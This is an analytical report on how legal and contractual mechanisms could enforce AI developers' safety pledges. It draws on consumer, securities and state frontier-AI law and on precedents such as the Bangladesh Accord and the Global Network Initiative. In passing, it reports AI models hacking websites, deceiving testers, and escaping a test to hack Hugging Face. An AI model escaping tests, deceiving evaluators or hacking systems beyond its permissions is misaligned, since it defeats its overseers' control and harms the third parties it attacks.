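Nike argued that it was taking part in a political controversy, where the First Amendment protects even many false statements. In 2002 the California Supreme Court disagreed, 4–3. The court held that Nike's claims were commercial speech because a seller had made them about its own operations, to an audience that included its customers, to protect its sales. The First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that is false or misleading.

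The federal government supported Nike when the case reached the US Supreme Court. The Court heard argument but dismissed the case in June 2003 without deciding the question. Nike settled that September, before any court had decided whether its statements were false, and agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories.

*Nike v. Kasky* is a comparison case, since Washington had not refused to endorse Nike's labour standards. It still matters to AI developers because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California. However, the ruling covered factual claims about existing conditions rather than promises. Californian voters also narrowed the law in 2004, so private plaintiffs can now sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's attorney general can still sue without showing such a loss, and can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

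#### The 2026 inquiries and lawsuits

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, after a series of incidents in which models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. In October, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wanted to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

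Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies that it did not name. The demands are a way to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. They don't establish that anyone broke the law, nor are they an attempt to enforce the Seoul pledge. The FTC can call a company's practice unfair even if the company promised nothing, as long as the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the injury outweighs or equals the benefits.

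Still, an administration that rejected the international safety agenda is using an old domestic law to question companies about safety. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. The agency also decides whom to investigate, and a company that has said more about safety has given an unfriendly regulator more statements to check. Anthropic had warned prospective investors that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) said the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this.

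State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer laws without the federal government's agreement. In October 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Most of the allegations concern harm to children and other users, but the states also say OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. If a court accepts that argument, the same reasoning will probably apply to safety frameworks. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

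States can seek large sums because they count violations separately. Florida sued OpenAI in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over harm to young users of its social networks.

### Securities law

Securities law protects people who buy a company's shares or bonds. The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, bans false statements and misleading half-truths on matters important to investors. To win damages, an investor must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money when the truth came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue without proving reliance or loss, and it can seek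 fines and make a company give up its gains.

Broad promises seldom meet this test. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a claim based partly on a health insurer's code of ethics. The court held that general statements about integrity and compliance were too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A company that says it takes AI safety seriously is unlikely to be sued for that statement alone.

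Precise claims are riskier. In January 2019 a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of manipulating dam safety audits and of assuring investors that all its dams had been certified as stable. Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case. The SEC had authority over Vale's statements because the company's shares traded in New York. Brazil had not declined to endorse Vale's safety claims, so this is a comparison case, but it shows that a host government can punish false claims.

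AI developers face more of this risk when they sell shares to the public, as Anthropic applied to do in 2026. Buyers in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company knew it was false. American law normally shields companies' forecasts and plans if they come with proper warnings, but not in an initial public offering. A developer that stated in its registration document that it tests every model against fixed limits would have to be sure that this was true.

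Investors' interests can differ from the public's, however. If a company makes more money by breaking a safety pledge, its shareholders have no loss to recover. And if it has warned investors that competition may lead it to relax its safety rules, they cannot easily complain that it misled them when it does.

### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law to turn AI safety frameworks into legal obligations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk,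 uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The attorney general has to prove that the company failed to follow its own framework, but not that a customer was deceived or an investor lost money. The law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

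Outsiders rarely know whether a company has followed its own procedures. SB 53 therefore protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a violation, and lets them sue over retaliation. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the arrangement behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify what they claim. As a result, the law makes the framework compulsory but leaves most of its substance to the company. A developer must have a threshold, but the law does not specify how much risk is too much. The developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

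Late amendments softened SB 53 before the legislature passed it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer's loss of control over a model, for example, is reportable only if it causes death or injury. This limit mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

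New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature originally passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban, which would have put a version of the Seoul promise into law with a standard set outside the companies.

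Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, with the same maximum penalties as New York. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law's main innovation is an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither New York nor California requires. The audits begin in 2028. Under an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor could have no financial interest in the developer and would see unredacted documents, and the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Such audits would give the attorney general evidence that in California may have to come from a whistleblower.

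The deadline for reporting serious incidents is also shorter in Illinois (72 hours, the same as in New York) than in California (15 days), according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, notes that the two newer laws, New York's and Illinois's, expressly rule out private lawsuits, so members of the public cannot enforce them.

The US federal government opposes state regulation of AI and can limit these laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer may meet Illinois's requirements by complying with federal ones that are at least equivalent.

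### One Seoul promise under four laws

The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks below their own thresholds. Suppose a large American developer's framework rules out releasing any model that would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer's tests show that a new model would give such help and that the model's safeguards don't work. The developer releases it anyway, in Europe and the United States. Its legal position depends heavily on what it says and on whether it changes the framework before the release.

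| Law | The company says nothing | The company says it followed its framework | The company first weakens the threshold and explains why |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably a breach | Probably a breach, with misleading evidence as a further problem | Probably still a breach |
| US consumer law | Possible claim, if the framework is still public | Strong claim, if the statement matters to customers | Weak claim |
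| US securities law | Weak claim | Strong claim, if the company knew and investors lost money | Weak claim |
| California's SB 53 | Breach of the duty to comply | Breach, and probably a false statement too | Probably no breach |

California's law is the simplest to apply when a company breaks its own rule, because the attorney general would compare the framework with the test results and the release. Under consumer or securities law, a lawyer would first have to explain why a statement about biological weapons influenced someone's decision to subscribe to a chatbot or buy shares. Those cases are much easier if the company gave customers or investors a false assurance, so companies face more legal risk from describing a breach dishonestly than from the breach itself.

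The larger problem, shown in the last column, is that companies can change their own frameworks. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI dropped the thresholds that its Grok 4 model had exceeded. If it had been, a company in xAI's position could have changed its framework before the release and published its reasons. The public would have learned of the change, but the attorney general would have had little to enforce.

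Only the European rules impose a standard that the company cannot rewrite. The Commission would assess whether the developer had properly evaluated and reduced the model's risks, and the developer could not meet that standard just by lowering its own threshold. The Commission could also order the company to restrict or withdraw the model, while SB 53 provides only for a fine. For a developer with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine would be €300 million, while California's $1 million per violation would be about 0.01 per cent of turnover.

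The vague thresholds that Stelling and colleagues criticised further weaken the American legal routes. If the hypothetical company had promised only to avoid "unacceptable" risks, it could plausibly say it had judged the risk acceptable, and neither a consumer agency nor the California attorney general could easily prove otherwise.

The Seoul pledge also covered development, which these laws cover less fully. Consumer law barely applies to a model that no customer has used. SB 53 covers extensive internal use, but only by requiring the company to follow its own policy on such use. The EU code calls for signatories to assess a model's risks during development, but the Commission has less power over a company that never offers the model in Europe.

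### Do companies respond by promising less?

If companies can be punished only for breaking promises, the safest course is to promise nothing. Nike's behaviour fits this prediction. After the Californian ruling in 2002, it stopped publishing its corporate responsibility report and blamed the litigation. It resumed in 2005, after the case had ended and voters had restricted such lawsuits, and its new report disclosed the names and addresses of about 700 supplier factories. One company's decisions can't establish how others would behave, but the timing strongly suggests that Nike had more to disclose than it was willing to publish under threat of a lawsuit.

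Meta's refusal to sign the EU code and xAI's partial signature also show that companies are more selective about promises that have legal consequences. But Meta is still subject to the AI Act. A company gains much less by declining to make a promise when the law imposes the underlying duty on everyone.

SB 53 lies between these two situations. A large developer must publish a framework, but it can make that framework vaguer. A measurable threshold carries more legal risk than a promise to use judgement, because it gives the attorney general something definite to enforce. The law may therefore discourage the precision that the Seoul commitments asked for.

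The evidence does not yet show that liability has led developers to weaken their safety pledges. Liability cannot explain every case in which a leading developer has weakened its promise to pause. In April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system. OpenAI gave competition as its reason.

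OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 but called for a stronger version after its models hacked Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI may have been sincere, or it may have been trying to repair its reputation. The request also fits a commercial motive, because a company that already has to improve its safety measures benefits if its competitors must do the same. Meta likewise urged its competitors to adopt similar child-safety measures soon after its settlement with the states.

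The objection is therefore strongest against consumer and securities law, which punish misleading statements but let most companies say nothing on the subject. It is weaker against SB 53 and weakest against the AI Act. Legislators can reduce the problem further by protecting honest mistakes, as California does, and by setting a minimum that applies to companies whether or not they promise anything. New York's original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have set such a minimum, but the state removed it before the law took effect.

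## When have supply-chain codes changed what factories do?

A company can make its pledge binding without waiting for a legislature by signing a contract with someone who will enforce it. About 40 clothing brands did this with trade unions in 2013, after a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh.

Until then, brands had relied mainly on supply-chain codes, which are promises about conditions in factories the brands do not own. A factory has little reason to follow a code until the brand makes it a condition of its orders. An inspector, usually one the brand pays, then visits and lists the problems, and the factory gets a deadline to fix them. If the factory misses the deadline, the brand can reduce its orders or stop buying from it.

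Supply-chain codes can fail. Managers can hide a problem before a visit, and a brand may put low prices ahead of fixing a blocked staircase. The threat of losing orders seems to matter a great deal. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) cites a study of Gap's suppliers by Matthew Amengual and Greg Distelhorst, who compared factories that narrowly passed and narrowly failed the company's audits. A failing grade improved a factory's compliance if Gap also threatened to buy less from it.

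### The Accord and the Alliance

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed five clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,134 workers. Many large buyers were already monitoring their Bangladeshi suppliers, each under its own code.

Three weeks later, brands and unions agreed a five-year contract, the Bangladesh Accord's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). It set duties for each step at which the older codes could fail:

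- An independent chief inspector examined the factories and published a report on each within six weeks.
- Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs by fixed deadlines.
- If a supplier refused, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
- Brands had to agree prices that made the repairs affordable, or help to pay for them in some other way.

The published reports named the factory but not the brands that bought from it.

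The Accord also let unions act against a brand that neglected these duties. A dispute went first to a committee of three company and three union representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. Either side could then appeal to a private arbitration tribunal, whose decision was binding. The winner could enforce that decision in the courts of the brand's home country, under a treaty on foreign arbitration awards that most countries have joined.

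Courts in a brand's home country could therefore enforce the Accord without their government's endorsement. A judge can refuse to enforce an arbitration award that conflicts with public policy, and a hostile government could try to change the law, but a government's indifference would not protect a brand that broke its promise.

Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord. According to Boudreau, they objected to the unions' role and to binding arbitration. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network that campaigns for garment workers, Gap had already rejected a forerunner of the Accord in October 2012 and chosen to monitor its own factories. In July 2013 Gap, Walmart, Target and others formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, required repairs and trained workers, and a factory that failed to comply lost the business of every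 member. But unions were not parties to the Alliance's agreement and could not take its members to arbitration. Its members also made weaker commitments to finance repairs.

Together the two schemes covered 60 to 70 per cent of the industry, according to Boudreau, and the Bangladeshi government was responsible for the rest. The table compares the two schemes near the end of their first terms. The Accord's figures come mainly from Anner's *Binding Power* (2018), a study from Penn State's Center for Global Workers' Rights. The Alliance's come from Boudreau and the scheme's final report, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) summarises.

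| | Accord, March 2018 | Alliance, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | about 220 | 29 |
| Factories covered | 1,621 | 600–700 |
| Workers covered | 2.5 million | 1.21 million |
| Identified hazards repaired | 74% | 93% |
| Factories cut off | 96 | 178 |
| Could unions take a brand to arbitration? | Yes | No |

The Alliance's higher repair rate does not show that it did better, because new factories kept joining the Accord with unrepaired hazards and the Alliance had nine more months. Completion rates also depend heavily on how completion is defined. In August 2019 the president of Bangladesh's garment manufacturers' association said that only 200 of 1,600 factories had met all the Accord's requirements, according to Reuters' *Only one in eight Bangladesh garment factories passed international safety inspection* (2019). Yet Anner had counted 795 factories that had fixed at least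 90 per cent of the hazards from their first inspection. Both counts can be true, because inspectors had found about 80 hazards per factory on average, and a single unrepaired one kept a factory out of the 200.

Some of the repairs were important. In 2013, 97 per cent of the Accord's factories had gates that could trap workers inside during a fire, and by March 2018 nearly all had fixed the problem. Expensive work went more slowly. At that point 823 factories still lacked adequate fire detection and alarm systems, and 1,247 were behind schedule.

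Anner credits the Accord's success to its binding contract, the unions' power, its published reports and its requirement that brands share the cost. The Alliance's record complicates this explanation because it had no arbitration for unions, yet it repaired most of the hazards it found and cut off a much larger share of its factories than the Accord did. In both schemes, the immediate pressure on a factory owner was the prospect of losing many customers at once. But the Alliance might have done less on its own, since it coordinated with the Accord and its members were constantly compared with brands that had promised more.

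### The arbitration cases

Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used the Bangladesh Accord's arbitration clause twice, in July and October 2016, against two global fashion brands whose names remain secret. The unions alleged that the brands had not made suppliers repair hazards on time and had not ensured that the factories could afford the work, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

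The cases moved slowly, partly because the Accord's arbitration clause was poorly drafted. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame, supported arbitration in principle but criticised the clause in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, within days of the Accord's completion. The clause did not specify where a tribunal should sit or which institution should administer the case, so the two sides had to agree on both. The tribunal did not rule that it could hear the claims until September 2017, 14 months after the first filing, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The Accord's 2018 successor named The Hague as the seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as the administrator.

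Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. One settled in December 2017 for an undisclosed sum. The other settled the following month and agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, plus $300,000 to a fund run by the two union federations, according to IndustriALL. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. Because of the settlements, no tribunal decided how hard a brand must press a supplier or how much it must pay.

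The Accord's weakest results were on its promise to make repairs affordable. Factories paid for most of the work, under pressure from buyers. Meanwhile, Anner found that the price of Bangladeshi trousers exported to the United States fell by 13 per cent after Rana Plaza. These prices cover purchases by many companies outside the Accord, so they do not prove that its members broke their promise. A fair price is also much harder to define than a hazard such as a locked gate, which an inspector can photograph.

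Two large companies paid to settle claims that they had neglected a voluntary safety commitment. Nobody can bring such a claim under the Seoul commitments on AI.

### What the governments did

The Accord was a private contract, so no government had to sign it. According to the Accord's text, Bangladesh's own fire safety plan "expressly welcomes" contributions from others. The European Commission, the ILO and the Bangladeshi government also launched a Sustainability Compact in July 2013, which promoted better labour standards in the same industry.

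The American position is less clear. NYU Stern (2017), a business school that studied both schemes, lists the US and Bangladeshi governments among the Alliance's founders, although its members were all companies. *Final Evaluation of Improving Fire and Building Safety for Bangladesh's RMG Workers* (O'Brien, 2018) assessed a separate safety project that the US Labor Department paid for. In June 2013 the United States suspended trade preferences for Bangladesh over workers' rights. The US government may have been closer to the Alliance, but there is no sign that it opposed the Accord.

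Both schemes are therefore comparison cases, not strict examples of companies committing to safety measures that their home governments decline to endorse. The Accord's American members do not change this. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (Alford 2013) lists Calvin Klein, which belongs to the American company PVH, among the early supporters. PVH accepted a stronger commitment than most of its American competitors did, but it was not defying its government.

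The more serious opposition came from the host country. In 2018 a Bangladeshi court issued a restraining order that would have forced the Accord to leave, as Quartz reported. The contract bound the brands but could not guarantee that inspectors would be allowed to work in Bangladesh. In 2019 the Accord agreed with the country's manufacturers on a 281-day transition, and in June 2020 a new Bangladeshi body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, took over its staff and inspections. Brands, unions and manufacturers each have six of the 18 seats on the council's board, so factory owners now help govern the body that inspects them.

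The brands renewed their original five-year contract in 2018, 2021 and 2023, and more than 190 brands now take part, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon.

By June 2026, the RMG Sustainability Council's inspectors had confirmed the repair of 81 per cent of 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories, according to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The council changed its method in January, so the rate isn't comparable with earlier ones. It counts boilers separately. Inspectors had confirmed only 13 per cent of boiler repairs, but the rate rises to 73 per cent when it includes repairs that factories say are ready for inspection. Much of that gap may be an inspection backlog, since regular follow-up visits began only in June 2025.

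### Did enforcement cause the improvements?

Repair rates alone can't show how much would have changed without the brands. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial on safety committees that Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, ran with the Alliance in 2017 and 2018. Workers and managers on these committees look for hazards together. Bangladeshi law had required the committees since 2013, but the government barely enforced it.

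When the Alliance was about to start enforcement, Boudreau randomised which factories went first. Of 84 factories with almost 92,000 workers, 41 received the enforcement programme immediately and 43 waited. The programme consisted of two days of training, a written action plan and six months of close monitoring. Factories that repeatedly failed to submit evidence could be suspended. Researchers visited each factory three times over about ten months. Four factories dropped out, leaving 80 in the main results.

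After three to four months of the programme, an index of compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the treated factories than in the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely results vary.) As one component of that index, 56 per cent of treated committees had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 per cent of the others. An index of safety conditions and awareness rose by about 0.15 standard deviations. Visits to factory clinics fell by around 15 per cent, though only 62 factories had usable records. Boudreau found no significant effect on wages or employment, and no sign that productivity suffered.

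Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed factories but by only 0.08 in the others, where workers also became less satisfied with their jobs. A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, the gain in compliance had lasted, but the gain in safety had roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant.

The trial tests what happens when buyers start to enforce one more rule. It does not measure the effect of the whole Alliance, because the factories that waited were also under its general supervision. The programme did not speed up building repairs. The trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths, and it did not test whether arbitration would have helped.

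Boudreau also found a weakness in the Alliance's own monitoring. In 13 of the 36 treated factories that had started the programme, the committee had done no risk assessment by the second visit, but the Alliance had recorded one for all 13. In a couple of cases, the researchers concluded that the factory had falsified the document.

A second study, *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023), covered the whole industry using six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey. It measured how conditions for garment workers changed relative to other workers after Rana Plaza, and compared that change between the main exporting districts and the rest of the country. This design removes trends that affected all garment workers or everyone in the exporting districts. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and wages rose by about 10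 per cent.

These effects are much larger than Boudreau's, but they concern different outcomes. The index of conditions covers sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, injuries, dangerous work and harassment (Nagashima, 2024, *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*). It does not record whether a building is sound. The estimate also combines the effects of everything that followed the disaster, including a government-ordered rise in the lowest monthly minimum wage from 3,000 to 5,300 taka.

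The result for wages is also less secure than the result for conditions. An earlier version, *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020), compared garment workers with a weighted mix of workers in other industries. It found that conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but that women's wages had fallen by about 20 per cent three years after the collapse. Conditions improved under both methods, but the effect on wages changed direction.

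### The Sullivan Principles

American companies in South Africa had tried a different kind of code under apartheid, the system of racial segregation and white rule. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia and a director of General Motors, launched the code in March 1977 with 12 companies. They promised to desegregate their workplaces, treat employees equally, pay equal wages for equal work, train black workers, promote more of them into management, and improve their housing, schooling and health. In 1984 Sullivan added a duty to work against the apartheid laws.

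The signatories ran their own South African operations, so no buyer could punish them by moving its orders. Sullivan relied on published grades instead. Each company regularly completed a questionnaire, and Arthur D. Little, an American consulting firm, sorted the companies by whether they were making good progress, making some progress or needed to do more. The grades were based largely on the companies' own reports, but universities and public pension funds used them to decide which shares to sell, and in 1982 Connecticut passed a law that tied state investments partly to a company's rating.

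Washington supported the principles but did not want to make them compulsory. The Carter administration encouraged companies to sign them. In 1983 the House of Representatives voted to make them law, but the Reagan administration preferred to keep them voluntary and the measure failed. Reagan changed course only when Congress was close to passing sanctions. His executive order of 9 September 1985 set similar labour standards for American companies with at least 25 employees in South Africa, and denied government help with export marketing to companies that ignored them. Congress went further in October 1986, overriding Reagan's veto to enact a code of conduct and broad sanctions.

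This too is a comparison case, because the US government endorsed the companies' promises but declined to enforce them. The code gave legislators a ready-made text, but an administration that opposed sanctions could also cite it to argue that American companies were already helping. Protests and the violence in South Africa probably did more than the companies' example to change the politics in Washington.

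Sullivan eventually decided that his code was not enough. In May 1985 he gave South Africa two years to abolish apartheid. It did not, and in June 1987 he called on American companies to leave within nine months and on the United States to impose a trade embargo. He still believed that the code had improved working lives and opened jobs to black employees, but the main structures of apartheid remained and black South Africans still could not vote.

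His verdict separates changes a company can make itself, such as desegregating its canteen, from those it can't, such as giving its employees the vote. American companies also employed only about 1 per cent of South Africa's workforce, so even perfect compliance would not have changed conditions for most workers.

### Which of these features do AI pledges have?

The evidence is strongest for inspection combined with the threat of lost business. The Gap study points to that combination, both Bangladeshi schemes relied on it, and Boudreau's trial shows that closer enforcement by buyers can change what factories do. Publishing results plausibly helps too, but the evidence is less direct because no study here isolates its effect. Under the Alliance, buyers got most repairs done without giving unions a right to arbitration. The Accord's contract added a way for unions to act when a brand put too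 little pressure on its suppliers.

AI pledges are strongest on publication. Most of the larger signatories to the Seoul commitments have published safety frameworks, and outside groups grade them much as Arthur D. Little graded Sullivan's companies. But a framework, like a factory's repair plan, describes what the company intends to do rather than what an inspector found. Outside testers see some models before release, usually on terms the developer sets, and no independent chief inspector can enter every signatory's offices and publish the findings. The 13 missing risk assessments in Bangladesh show the risk of relying on a company's own records, even when someone is nominally checking them.

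Buyer leverage is harder to reproduce in AI. A clothing brand that promised safe factories mostly promised to discipline other companies, and it could choose among more than 4,000 suppliers in Bangladesh. An AI developer that promises to withhold a dangerous model has to restrain itself, as Sullivan's signatories did. Its large customers could threaten to leave, but only a few companies make frontier models, and a customer may have little reason to give up the most capable one over a risk that falls mainly on other people.

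Developers could more easily copy the Accord's contract. They could agree with an outside body to fixed tests, inspections and deadlines, and give that body the right to seek arbitration. An award against an American developer would not depend on White House approval of the pledge. The two Bangladeshi cases suggest that such a contract should name the tribunal in advance, define each duty precisely, and set the remedy, since a payment of a few million dollars would hardly deter a company with billions in revenue from releasing a model.

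## Does the Global Network Initiative protect users from a member's own government?

Each technology company in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) promises to protect its users' privacy and freedom of expression when any government, including the company's own, demands personal data or censorship. Independent assessors check how the companies handle these demands. The companies' conduct is much harder to observe than hazards in the Bangladeshi factories, where inspectors could photograph a locked gate and publish what they found.

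Microsoft, Google and Yahoo launched the initiative in October 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025) counts 22 founding members, and *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026) gives the membership as 125.

### China and Congress

The three companies joined after a series of scandals in China. Yahoo's Chinese operation gave the authorities account information that helped identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed details of a censorship order to a website in New York. A Chinese court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2005. At the end of that year Microsoft removed the blog of another Chinese journalist, and in January 2006 Google opened a censored search engine for China.

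Members of Congress attacked the companies at a hearing in February 2006. A bill introduced that month, the Global Online Freedom Act, would have restricted where American internet companies could store users' data and what they could give to governments that censored the internet. Congress never passed it, but the criticism continued. In November 2007 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee told Yahoo's executives that they were moral "pygmies". By then the companies had been negotiating a common set of principles for most of the year.

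The pledge at first suited opinion in Washington because it offered Congress an alternative to legislation and directed attention to foreign censors. In January 2010 the secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, praised the initiative in a speech on internet freedom. GNI is a comparison case because the US government did not decline to endorse its principles. The conflict came when the US government itself made secret demands of member companies.

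### What members promise

A company can follow the principles without breaking the law. When a government demands data or censorship, the company should ask for the demand in writing, with its legal basis and the name of the responsible official. It should interpret the demand narrowly, ask the government to change it if it is too broad, and consider going to court if the demand appears to violate domestic law or international human rights standards. Where the law allows, the company should also tell users what has happened. GNI's guidelines acknowledge that no company can challenge every demand.

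A company that fights an order for user data, loses and hands the data over has therefore still kept its pledge to follow the principles. This limits the protection users can expect from any member, particularly in its home country, which it can't easily leave.

Members also have obligations before they receive any government demand. In a submission to the United Nations, the Global Network Initiative says its requirements include overseeing risks to users' rights, carrying out continuing human rights checks and being open about company policies.

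### How an assessment works

A new member assesses itself after a year. Independent assessments follow every two to three years. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) and its *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) describe the main steps:

1. The company chooses an assessor from a pool that GNI has accredited, and the two agree on the cost and timetable.
2. GNI's non-company members suggest cases to examine. The company and the assessor settle the list, which typically has eight cases, and the assessor must explain why any suggested case is missing.
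3. The assessor reads internal documents and interviews staff, which can take up to six months. Standard questions cover the company's policies, and the cases show how those policies worked in practice.
4. Either the company or the assessor writes the first draft of most of the report. If the company writes it, the assessor must verify it. The company can also correct errors and identify confidential material to leave out.
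5. Members of GNI's Accountability Committee review the report and make an initial decision. The Board makes the final one.
6. GNI and the company report publicly on the results, and the company must follow up the recommendations.

The Board decides whether the company is making "a good faith effort" to follow the principles and is getting better at it. It doesn't grade the company or judge how it handled any individual case. The cases are illustrations, and nobody claims they represent all the demands a company receives.

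The company has considerable influence over its assessment because it picks the assessor and may draft much of the report. Non-company members have some influence too. In the 2021/22 round, 68 of the 88 cases reflected their suggestions, and they held 12 of the 22 seats on the Board.

### Yahoo's secret challenge

While Yahoo was helping to write the principles, it was fighting an American surveillance order that it could not mention to the other founders.

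In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law on foreign intelligence. It let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order a company to help monitor people they reasonably believed to be outside the United States, without a warrant for each person. When the government served such orders on Yahoo that November, the company refused to comply. It argued that the surveillance would violate the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, partly because it would also capture Americans' communications.

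The government took the dispute to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. In April 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed, but the court refused to delay the order until the appeal was over. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight.

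Yahoo began to comply in May 2008. In August the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review upheld the orders on appeal. It held that the government did not need a warrant for this kind of foreign intelligence surveillance and that the government's safeguards made the searches reasonable. GNI launched two months later.

Yahoo had done almost exactly what the principles recommend. It had questioned a broad demand, gone to court and complied only after losing. But the court's opinion, published in January 2009, left out the company's name, and the public did not learn that it was Yahoo until June 2013. The government released about 1,500 pages of the case file in September 2014. Congress had condemned Yahoo for giving in to China, but for more than four years the company could not cite its resistance at home in its defense. Such secrecy can keep the public from knowing whether a company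 has kept its promises.

### Snowden and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

In June 2013 *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). They described Prism, a programme that collected the communications of foreign targets from nine American companies, including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google and Facebook. Facebook had joined GNI the month before. The companies denied that the agency had direct access to their servers. The programme's legal basis was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which had replaced the law that Yahoo challenged.

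The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group and a member of GNI since the start, resigned on 10 October 2013. It no longer believed that member companies could speak freely about their own privacy and security systems, and it was unwilling to take part without knowing what compromises the government had forced on them. EFF acknowledged that many people in the industry disliked the secrecy and that GNI had called for greater transparency. But it doubted that even an independent audit could uncover what a government did secretly in the name of national security.

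GNI responded by continuing the assessments and lobbying for changes to the law. It published the results of its first round of assessments three months later, in January 2014. The Board had found Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in compliance, as Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* noted. Human Rights First (2014), a member with a seat on the Board, welcomed the report as a milestone. However, GNI's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that the companies had cited attorney-client privilege and other concerns to limit the assessors' access to information.

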